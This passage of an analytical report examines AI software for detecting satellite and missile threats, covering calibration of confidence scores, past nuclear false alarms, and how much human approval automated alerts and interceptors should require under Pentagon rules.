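A standard detector that examined single satellites scored 0.23 against all the harmless pairs, far worse than guessing. LSTM-AD performed best when the data included simulated approaches, but Kwon and Yoon traced this to its ability to distinguish two kinds of simulated data. They estimate that on real data it would raise a false alarm for about one in five station-keeping burns.

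PairWatch separated all 11 real approaches from the 82 harmless test records that did not involve the German pair. Redrawing this sample cannot show whether the result was an accident of small numbers, because any sample drawn from perfectly separated records is also perfectly separated. Kwon and Yoon redrew it 1,000 times, got perfect separation every time, and concluded that the result was not an accident. With so few records, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, or 360 false alarms a fortnight if the software watched 10,000 such pairs.

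The number of pairs is also a problem. 10,000 satellites form 50 million pairs, and tripling the number of satellites would multiply the pairs by nine. PairWatch takes 5 milliseconds to check each pair, so a single processor would need almost three days to check all 50 million. That is manageable for a two-week record, especially if the software first discards pairs whose satellites are in very different orbits.

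Kwon and Yoon also tested PairWatch on Shijian-21, a Chinese satellite that approached one of China's own dead BeiDou navigation satellites in January 2022 and towed it to a graveyard orbit. PairWatch rated this approach as more suspicious than the median Russian one, and Kwon and Yoon count this as a success. PairWatch did correctly detect a close approach, but the approach was not hostile by the paper's definition, which covers only targets that the approaching country does not own.

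### Agatha

Agatha is an AI system for finding unusual satellites inside large constellations. Slingshot Aerospace built it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. The worry is that a country could hide a spy satellite or a weapon among thousands of similar communications satellites. China, for instance, had launched 368 satellites for two planned mega-constellations by June 2026, according to the Space Force.

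The project began in March 2023, and DARPA received the results in January 2024. Slingshot Aerospace announced them that June and said it had trained Agatha on more than 60 years of simulated constellation data. Payload's *Slingshot Aerospace and DARPA’s AI Spy Satellite Solution, Agatha* describes the data as 30 constellations, each simulated over two years, some with hostile satellites. The "60 years" is therefore probably 30 times two, and Agatha learned from at most two years of history for any one constellation.

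Agatha uses inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer sets a goal and the software learns how to reach it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a goal that would explain it. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each satellite's operator is trying to maximise

R = w₁C − w₂F + w₃N

where C is the coverage it gives customers, F is the fuel it burns and N is the time it spends near other countries' satellites. The software searches for the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that make the satellite's actual movements the best choice. If w₃ is close to zero for 999 satellites and large for one, that one deserves a closer look. Slingshot's announcement does not give Agatha's own formula, but it lists the inputs, which include positions, brightness, and the times and places at which satellites communicate with the ground.

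For the real-world test, Slingshot ran Agatha on commercial constellations and asked the operators about the satellites it flagged. The operators confirmed that these differed from the rest in hardware, mission or operating settings. The test shows that software trained on simulations can find real differences without being told where to look. But Slingshot did not publish how many satellites Agatha flagged, how many of those were false alarms, or how many unusual satellites it missed. All the confirmed outliers were harmless, so the test could not show whether Agatha can tell a hostile satellite from one with an experimental antenna.

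Slingshot nevertheless said the method addresses why satellites behave as they do and "what their intentions are". By 2024 the Agatha research project was complete and Slingshot was discussing deployment with the US government and commercial companies, but neither its announcement nor DefenseScoop's report named a customer.

### What US intelligence is worried about

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published the third edition of its unclassified report *Challenges to Security in Space* in October 2026. Karabashian (2026) quotes it at length in *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026*. He writes for DeepSat, a company that wants to sell satellite services in very low orbit and so has a commercial interest in the threats to satellites in higher orbits.

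In *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, David (2026) reports that the DIA describes Russian satellites that shadow American national security satellites, one of them from within about 93 km, and Chinese satellites with robotic arms. Both countries also have jammers, ground-based lasers that can interfere with satellites, and missiles that can destroy them. Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which the agency says could disable thousands of satellites. The agency also expects planned constellations to roughly triple the number of spacecraft in low orbit by 2030.

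The report comes from one side of a military rivalry. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, a Chinese military commentator accuses Washington of exaggerating the danger to justify its own build-up, which includes weapons in orbit. Even if Washington has an interest in exaggerating, its observations may be accurate, and independent trackers have confirmed some of the Russian approaches.

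Software that looks only for close approaches would miss many of the threats on the DIA's list. A nuclear weapon could damage a satellite without coming near it. Lasers and jammers on the ground don't change any satellite's orbit before they are used, and may not do so even then. Software would need intelligence reports, radio measurements or images of launch preparations to recognise those threats.

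### Can software infer intent?

Military users would like software to recognise threatening satellites. In 2024 Jacob Simmons, the senior enlisted leader of US Space Command, said the command needed to know "what's its intent" as well as what and where an object was, DefenseScoop reported.

A satellite's behaviour plausibly reveals something about its purpose. Fuel is limited and determines how long a satellite can work, so an owner who uses a lot of it presumably has a reason. When five satellites all use a lot of fuel to move into the orbital plane of one commercial satellite, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Repeated approaches add to the evidence. Russia's Luch 2 has repeatedly approached other satellites since 2023, and European authorities suspect it of eavesdropping, according to Supercluster.

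Satellites with different purposes can follow the same path. In the Agatha illustration, many sets of weights could explain one satellite's movements. A satellite that stays 1 km from another might be photographing it, listening to its signals or waiting for an order to ram it. RUSI points out that outsiders often can't tell what equipment a satellite carries. The owner can also change the satellite's purpose after it arrives without changing its orbit.

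Civil and military uses overlap too. CEPA's *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity’s Future in Outer Space* notes that any craft able to grab debris and pull it out of orbit could do the same to a working satellite. The Space Force lists Shijian-21, which has towed another satellite, among China's "inspection and repair" systems that could serve as weapons. The Pentagon is also acquiring inspection satellites, and a detector that tracks only motion would have to treat American and Russian inspections alike.

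Developers could have the software consider who owns a satellite, as analysts do. A Russian military satellite approaching the satellite of a company that supplies Ukraine is more worrying than a repair company's satellite doing the same. But the software's assessment would then depend partly on what analysts already believed about Russia, and an operator might mistake it for independent confirmation.

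Deception makes the problem harder. If Schiess is right that Cosmos 2612's approach was meant as a message, it had to look like preparation for an attack to be effective. Better tracking can't distinguish a convincing bluff from real preparation. An attacker could also have a satellite behave exactly like its neighbours until the day of the attack, which would give a system like Agatha nothing unusual to find.

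Claims about intent are also very hard to test. An engineer can check a predicted position against the next radar reading, but the owner's orders are secret, so there are few confirmed examples of hostile or harmless intent for training or testing the software. It would be safer for the Synthesis Engine to report what a satellite has done, how soon it could reach another and which explanations remain. Later readings can disprove a statement such as "Cosmos 2612 could be within 500 m of ICEYE-X36 in six hours". Calling the satellite hostile is a judgment, and an analyst should be able to see the evidence and assumptions behind it.

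## How far can the system's alerts be trusted?

DIU wants every alert to carry a confidence score. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the alerts the software scores at 90% turn out to be correct. Engineers can check this for common events such as satellite manoeuvres by comparing thousands of scores with what happened. They can't do that for an intercontinental nuclear attack, because there has never been one.

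### Confidence in what?

A confidence score has to refer to a specific claim. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the emergency call and heard the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that evaluated missile warnings, repeat "we have high confidence in the system". No second radar confirmed the track. Odom recalled in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that another radar had reported a track with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier. That track was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit. The October object was an old rocket body, also near the end of its orbit, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

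In both cases the radar had detected a real object, which justified high confidence that something was there but not that it was a missile. An alert from the Synthesis Engine could combine several such claims. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability that an object exists, 90% that an existing object on this path is a missile, and 70% that such a missile came from a particular country. The probability that all three claims are true is only about 62%. An alert that names the country next to the 99% figure would badly mislead a commander.

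### How engineers measure calibration

Suppose the software has issued 1,000 alerts, and analysts have since worked out which were correct. The figures in this table are invented.

| Score | Alerts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 30% | None |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more alerts:

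ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − score|

Here n is the number of alerts in a group and N is the total. The result is only 5.5 percentage points, but the gap is largest among the alerts with the highest scores, on which commanders are most likely to act. A quarter of those are wrong, when one in 20 should be. A buyer should therefore ask for the whole table.

Perfectly calibrated scores may still not help an analyst decide which alert to check first. Since 495 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, a program that scored every alert at 49.5% would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate correct alerts from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the score as a decimal and o is 1 for a correct alert and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The software in the table gets 0.22, and the program that scores every alert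 the same gets 0.25.

### When the real world differs from the training data

Calibration often fails when conditions change. One reason is that threats are much rarer in real use than in the training data. Developers may train a detector on equal numbers of threats and harmless events so that it has enough threats to learn from. If a score of 90% is correct for that mix, a threat is nine times as likely as a harmless event to produce the evidence behind it. But if only one event in 1,000 is a threat in real use, the same evidence means the probability of a threat is just 0.9%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true rate of threats. They can estimate it for satellite manoeuvres, but nobody knows the rate for nuclear attacks, and it changes with politics.

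A classifier that has to choose among five known missile types will divide 100% of the probability among those five, even when it receives data on a sixth. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they must then decide how unusual a reading has to be to count as unknown.

One of the AI models that Naveen and colleagues tested typically made errors about five times as large as it estimated. If such errors followed a bell curve, a range meant to contain the true position 95% of the time would contain it only about 30% of the time.

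### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose sensors record a million events, of which 1,000 are missile launches, and a detector catches 99% of the launches but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events. It would produce 990 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about half its alerts would be false despite the low error rate.

Now suppose a second sensor of the same quality has to agree before anyone issues an alert. If the sensors err independently, both will wrongly flag the same harmless event only one time in a million, which leaves about one false alert. But missed launches rise from 10 to 20, because a miss by either sensor now blocks the alert.

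Most of this gain can disappear if the sensors share a cause of error. The last three rows of the table apply if some of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors.

| Arrangement | Launches flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 980 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | 11 | 99% |
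| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 980 | 101 | 91% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms shared | 980 | 999 | 50% |

Two sensors might fail together because they share a clock that gives the wrong time or a computer that processes both feeds. Counting a single report twice has the same effect. Testing each sensor on its own would not reveal any of these problems, so testers also have to measure how often the sensors fail together.

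Attacks are much rarer than launches. If the million events included one attack, a single detector with the same error rates would raise about 1,000 false alerts for that one attack. If two independent sensors had to agree before raising an alert, the alert would still have only about a 50% chance of being real.

American warning crews faced a similar problem in 1979 and 1980. When data looked unusual, the command posts discussed them in a conference call. In their 1980 report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls in 18 months, or nearly seven a day. Another 147 calls concerned possible threats to North America, but none involved an actual attack. Real launches were far more common than attacks. In the late 1980s the warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces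 Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The warning came from a test scenario that had got into the live system.

The memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) include Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. They received critical data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the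 test data appeared.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later defense secretary, on what happened at the White House. Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates's account is second-hand, as he heard the story from Brzezinski.

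The National Security Archive says that software for testing NORAD's computers somehow sent its simulated attack to the live display, but newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

### June 1980: a chip that typed the number 2

To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 28 May 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. False missile counts appeared at two command posts for a few seconds, and nobody raised an alert that time. A reconstruction from declassified documents, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), gives this sequence for the night of 3 June:

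- **2:25 a.m.** Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it shows 200.
- **2:27** Bomber crews receive orders to board their aircraft and start the engines.
- **2:31** After a brief all-clear, the same display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- **2:37** The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines. A few minutes later it shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed.
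- **2:51** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:57** Officers end the emergency conference.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Yet the alert lasted more than half an hour. The 2023 reconstruction finds no good reason for the delay and attributes it to checklists that gave officers no way to declare that they did not trust the display.

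NORAD's own crew never saw the false numbers because data reached their screen by another route, as Brown explained in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The crew also had no display of what their computers were sending to everyone else. Engineers installed a software check to catch the error if it recurred, but the check missed it on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

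NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its crew a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft, except in unusual conditions.

People still disagree about how dangerous these events were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines and many more decisions were needed between starting engines and an attack. In 1985, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the result could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been very tense. The senators were probably right about that night,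 but the same checks might not work as well in a crisis.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, according to armscontrol.ru. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alert false.

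Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert: the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles, the satellite system was not yet trustworthy, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar evidence was the strongest, but radar could detect missiles only minutes later, once they had risen above the horizon. Expecting a larger attack was a reasonable guess about American plans, but it would have misled him if the attack had begun with a small strike. Much of the public story rests on what Petrov told interviewers years later. Soviet forces were meant to absorb an attack before retaliating, so a false warning might not have led to a launch anyway.

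Software that treated the five reports as independent would have greatly overestimated the odds of an attack. Suppose each report was ten times as likely during an attack as without one. Five independent reports would then multiply the odds by 100,000. But sunlight on clouds had caused all five, so the right factor was closer to 10.

The alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. A fusion system that reads intelligence reports would presumably start from a higher probability of attack in such a period. Suppose a sensor reading is 1,000 times as likely when there is an attack as when there is none. If the starting probability is one in a million, the reading raises it to about 0.1%. If tension has raised the starting probability to one in 1,000, the same reading raises it to about 50%. That result is correct if the estimate of tension is right, but false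 alarms will also get their highest scores in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to act on them.

### Which safeguards would data fusion change?

Better fusion software could have ended the American false alarms sooner. In 1980, a program could have compared each outgoing warning with the sensor data and found the mismatch in less than a second. But the same software could remove some of the clues that revealed the errors.

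| Safeguard | How fusion could strengthen it | How fusion could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A second kind of sensor | Automatic comparison within seconds | The software treats feeds with a shared fault as independent |
| Direct sensor data beside the processed picture | Links from each alert to the original readings | Operators look only at the combined picture |
| Separate displays that can disagree | A warning whenever sources conflict | Every command post receives the same error |
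| People's sense of what an attack looks like | A list of evidence against the alert | A false picture looks more consistent than random numbers |

The loss of separate displays worries me least in a system that keeps the old sensor feeds and most in one that replaces them.

Different command posts had different numbers, a clue that would disappear if everyone relied on one fused picture. DIU asks for provenance records, which would let an officer trace an alert to the readings behind it, but a busy officer may not open them unless the software displays conflicts prominently.

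Explanations of the system's alerts matter for the same reason. The 2023 reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, notes that officers took a display of random numbers seriously even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. An assessment from a sophisticated AI system would be harder to dismiss, and calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached that assessment.

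### Testing for events that almost never happen

If the software ran silently beside the existing system for a year and caught all 600 launches, testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.5% of similar launches. But most of those launches involve one missile or a few, without jamming or damaged sensors, so testers would learn little about how the software would perform in a mass attack.

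To be 95% confident that a system produces fewer than one false attack warning per decade, testers would have to run it for about 30 years without one. If engineers retrained it every month, by then they would be on their 360th version, and the early results might not apply to it.

Developers have to simulate attacks, and the simulations reflect the developers' assumptions. If they believe, as Petrov did, that any nuclear attack would be massive, every simulated attack will involve hundreds of missiles, and the software may learn to treat five missiles as harmless. Tests from the same simulator won't reveal this mistake.

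Even a known fault can be hard to test. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO concluded that nobody can build a system that covers all exceptions.

Testing can cause false alarms, as it did in 1979. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. The same risk applies to the Synthesis Engine, since DIU favours bidders who can simulate future threats. Developers should keep simulated attacks off live displays and mark them as simulated in the provenance record.

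Retraining creates another risk. DIU requires "capture of decision-support analytics into workflows and training models". This could mean that the system's own analyses, or analysts' responses to them, become training data. If an analyst accepts a wrong alert and the software learns from that decision, it will become more confident in the same mistake. Developers can reduce the risk by training only on independently confirmed outcomes and by testing each new version on a fixed set of cases excluded from training.

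DIU requires documents on the models, the training and test data, and how developers generated them. These would help government testers spot some of these problems, for example by showing whether the training data and the tests came from the same simulator. Provenance would help them trace errors. But neither the documents nor provenance would measure how often the software is wrong. Measuring that takes validation on representative cases, which DIU treats as an advantage in the competition but does not require.

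The government also needs enough people to do the checking. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems, and they question whether it can get the data it needs to monitor companies' proprietary products. Their publisher, the Brennan Center, is a policy institute that favours stricter oversight of military AI.

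### Deception and out-of-date facts

Calibration describes average performance on past cases, which may not predict how the system will perform against an enemy trying to fool it. Software that is right 99% of the time may be wrong every time in one unusual situation, and an enemy who discovers that situation can create it deliberately. An enemy can also fool separate sources at the same time, for instance by planting matching false evidence for a satellite camera and an informant.

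An adversary could also trigger false alarms to make a real attack easier to miss. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who had coped well with false data could also have coped with a real attack that came just after it. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. A system that lowers its scores after a run of false alarms would be vulnerable to this tactic.

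Data can also mislead without deception, because facts go out of date. Suppose 2% of the entries in a database become wrong each year and nobody corrects them. After ten years, about 18% will be wrong. Software may match a new image to one of the wrong entries with justified confidence and still reach a false conclusion. The provenance record should therefore show when somebody last checked each fact.

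A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran shows what may be at stake. American forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system at the time to help find and strike targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Without the official findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the software made an error, repeated an old one from a database,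 or had no part in the decision.

### The case for automation

People also make mistakes, and software could prevent some of them. A person who watches a screen for hours, waiting for something that almost never happens, will get tired and may miss it. Software can check every reading against every sensor without getting tired.

The false alarms of 1980 are evidence both for and against automation. On 3 June, one airborne command post took off while another stayed on the ground, probably because different officers were in charge. On 6 June, bomber crews started their engines even though the same fault had caused the earlier false alarm. Several later repairs added automation, such as programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the original data. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country could not do missile warning without computers.

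People also disagree when they have plenty of time, as the annotators of military news did in the test by Yu and colleagues. A program at least applies the same rule each time, so testers can find and measure its mistakes.

In some kinds of defence, people may have no time to check an alert. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, told a conference in September 2026 that airmen need to trust their systems when a threat leaves them only seconds. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people to approve actions at first and later let the systems act without approval. His company would benefit from that change. His argument is stronger for drones than for nuclear warning, where a false alarm could do far more harm than a wasted shot.

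A human check can also reject correct alerts. In the earlier example, a single detector raised 990 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Suppose an analyst rejects 95% of the false alerts but also 5% of the correct ones. About 50 false alerts would remain, and 95% of all remaining alerts would be correct, but the analyst would have rejected about 50 alerts for real launches. The benefit also depends on the analyst judging alerts independently. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to defer to software, and an analyst who accepts every alert would remove none of the 999 false ones.

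## Who decides what happens after an alert?

An analyst can reject a false alert only if the system waits for a decision, and DIU has left open whether it will. In its solicitation, DIU asks for alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With an analyst in the loop, nothing happens after an alert until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. An automated workflow doesn't require anyone to watch.

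### One alert in three modes

Suppose a satellite detects a hot plume rising from the ocean. One minute after ignition, software displays an alert for a ballistic missile heading towards North America, with a confidence score of 85%. The delays in this table are invented.

| Mode | When the warning goes out | What a person can check first |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in the loop | On approval, 2 minutes after the alert | The original readings, a second satellite's view, any shared fault, any announced missile test |
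| Human on the loop | After 15 seconds, unless somebody stops it | Whether the sources conflict, if the display makes that obvious |
| Automated | At once | Nothing, though a person can send a correction later |

The two minutes of checking take up about 7% of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. They give the analyst time to open the provenance record and find out whether two sources that seem to agree come from the same reading. Even with that time, the analyst will probably have to decide without radar, because three minutes after ignition the missile may still be below every radar's horizon.

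The first two modes also differ when the analyst is distracted or can't decide. An analyst in the loop would then hold up a real warning, while an analyst on the loop would let a false one go out. DIU's customers are therefore partly choosing which mistake they would rather risk when they choose between these modes.

In the automated mode, the warning goes out first and any correction follows it. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, bomber crews received orders to start their engines about two minutes after the first false numbers appeared. A correction that took two minutes to prepare would have arrived too late to prevent those orders.

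The Pentagon could use different modes for different steps. The same alert could go automatically to a radar that might confirm it, but require approval before going to the president.

### What an alert can set in motion

How much checking an alert needs depends on what happens next.

| Action | If the alert is false | If a correct alert waits 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing another sensor at the object | The sensor may miss something elsewhere | The object may move out of view |
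| Warning people | They take shelter or raise their readiness for nothing | They have less time to prepare |
| Firing an interceptor | The defender wastes it, or destroys a harmless rocket | The chance to hit may be gone |
| Ordering a retaliatory strike | It could start a nuclear war | Some forces may be lost, but those that survive can still respond |

Pointing another sensor is the easiest of these responses to automate, because a mistake usually does little harm and the new readings help show whether the alert was right. An attacker could stage a distraction to draw sensors away, so the software would need limits on how many it could redirect at once.

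Interception is the hardest case, because sometimes there is no time for a person to decide. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that an interceptor in orbit can hit a missile in its boost phase only while the engines are burning, and only if its orbit has brought it within range. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 35 seconds. A delay at DIU's 5-second latency limit would reduce that to 30, in which one officer might manage to approve one shot. If an enemy launched 100 missiles together, the officer would have 0.3 seconds for each.

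The software would also have to decide before it was clear where the rocket was going. A rocket carrying a satellite has a hot plume too, and some rockets carry people.

Defenders have minutes to decide whether to intercept a missile in midcourse, but they often have days to respond to a threat from another satellite. Commercial trackers flagged Cosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 six days before the two satellites were closest. Speed is a poor reason to automate the response to such an approach, although a missile fired from the ground could reach a satellite in low orbit within minutes.

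The possible responses in orbit now include force. The U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) covers a speech on 14 September 2026 in which Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the United States has weapons in orbit. He described them as "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action". Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no American official had acknowledged such weapons so plainly before. DIU's solicitation does not mention them, but an alert that labels a foreign satellite hostile matters more if a commander can attack the satellite than if the only choice is to move out of its way.

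Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, including in retaliation. People who want the option of launching before enemy warheads land argue that missiles in silos could otherwise be destroyed. But submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president who is unsure about a warning can wait and still respond. Faster alerts may help the president understand what is happening, but they don't justify letting software make the decision.

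### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

On the day of Meink's speech, General Michael Guetlein told the same conference how commanders would control the Golden Dome missile shield. He said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Defense Daily reports similar remarks, in which Guetlein said the system's users would choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated".

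Others want to go further. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that a massed or hypersonic attack would unfold so quickly that command and control must make decisions without human input, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025).

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept much of this. They agree that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. But they object that Guetlein described a slider without explaining who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system may then take by itself and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens when a track could be either a launch or debris, or when an enemy has learned what moves the slider.

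Guetlein told Defense Daily that "the warfighter" would choose the setting, which only partly answers the first question because the term could mean the officer at the console or a four-star general. The question about the enemy is probably the most serious. If a burst of cheap rockets switches the system to automatic fire, an attacker can launch them first and then present the software with something it is likely to misjudge. Commanders would also increase the automation in a crisis, when a system that factors in political tension gives false alarms its highest scores.

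### Three failures after detection

Gopalaswamy and Dant use three recent cases to argue that detection is often not the problem.

In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the strike killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones, but the interceptors cost a hundred times as much as the drones.

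Software like the Synthesis Engine might have helped most at Tower 22, where the task was to tell two drones apart. A system with access to the friendly drone's planned route could have flagged the extra aircraft. At Langley, it might have found clues about who was flying the drones, but it could not have given anyone the legal authority to shoot them down. It would have done little to reduce the cost of the missiles in the Red Sea.

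Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that the warships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". This seems too harsh, because the cost of an interceptor should be weighed against the damage the drone could have done to the ship and crew, not just the drone's price. They are right that a navy can run out of expensive missiles before its enemy runs out of cheap drones, and somebody has to decide in advance which targets justify using an interceptor.

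### Rules written in advance

Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules for Golden Dome's interceptors in orbit like those of Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks. In Israel, a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds and without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

A rule might allow automatic fire only if two kinds of sensor agree, the launch comes from a listed area, and a named commander has authorised it within the past hour. If any condition fails, the system would refer the decision to a person or hold fire. Lawyers and officers could debate each condition for months beforehand, since there would be no time during an attack. Testers could also check whether the software obeys each condition.

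The Israeli example supports automatic warnings better than automatic interception. A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a mistaken interception may destroy another country's rocket. Israel has also had thousands of real attacks to learn from. Golden Dome's operators will have to train on simulations, despite their weaknesses, and a small number of tests.

Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the Golden Dome contracts awarded so far and found no work on such rules, no models for rehearsing them and no tests of whether they work. Both work in the defence industry, and they want the government to hire a neutral contractor to connect everyone's systems, which would mean more work for firms of that kind. But the gap is real if they have reported the awards accurately.

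### Which rules would apply to the software?

The Pentagon's main rule on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use a weapon.

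That phrase allows a weapon to fire without a person approving every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version of the policy never used the words "human in the loop".

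The directive works mostly through reviews. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three has to approve it before anyone uses it in operations. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. A provision in the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and to include the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

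Software that only issues alerts isn't an autonomous weapon under this definition, because it doesn't engage targets. But the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose software may find, track and rank targets as long as an operator chooses which to attack. If the Pentagon connected the Synthesis Engine to an interceptor, reviewers could reasonably treat the two as one system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the whole software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more alert software under the directive.

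The directive may change soon or may have changed already. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His office listed six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

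The memorandum covers alert software because it applies to AI throughout the national security agencies. The agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations. But the memorandum does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in, so a human on the loop with 15 seconds to react might satisfy it.

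### The rules on nuclear decisions

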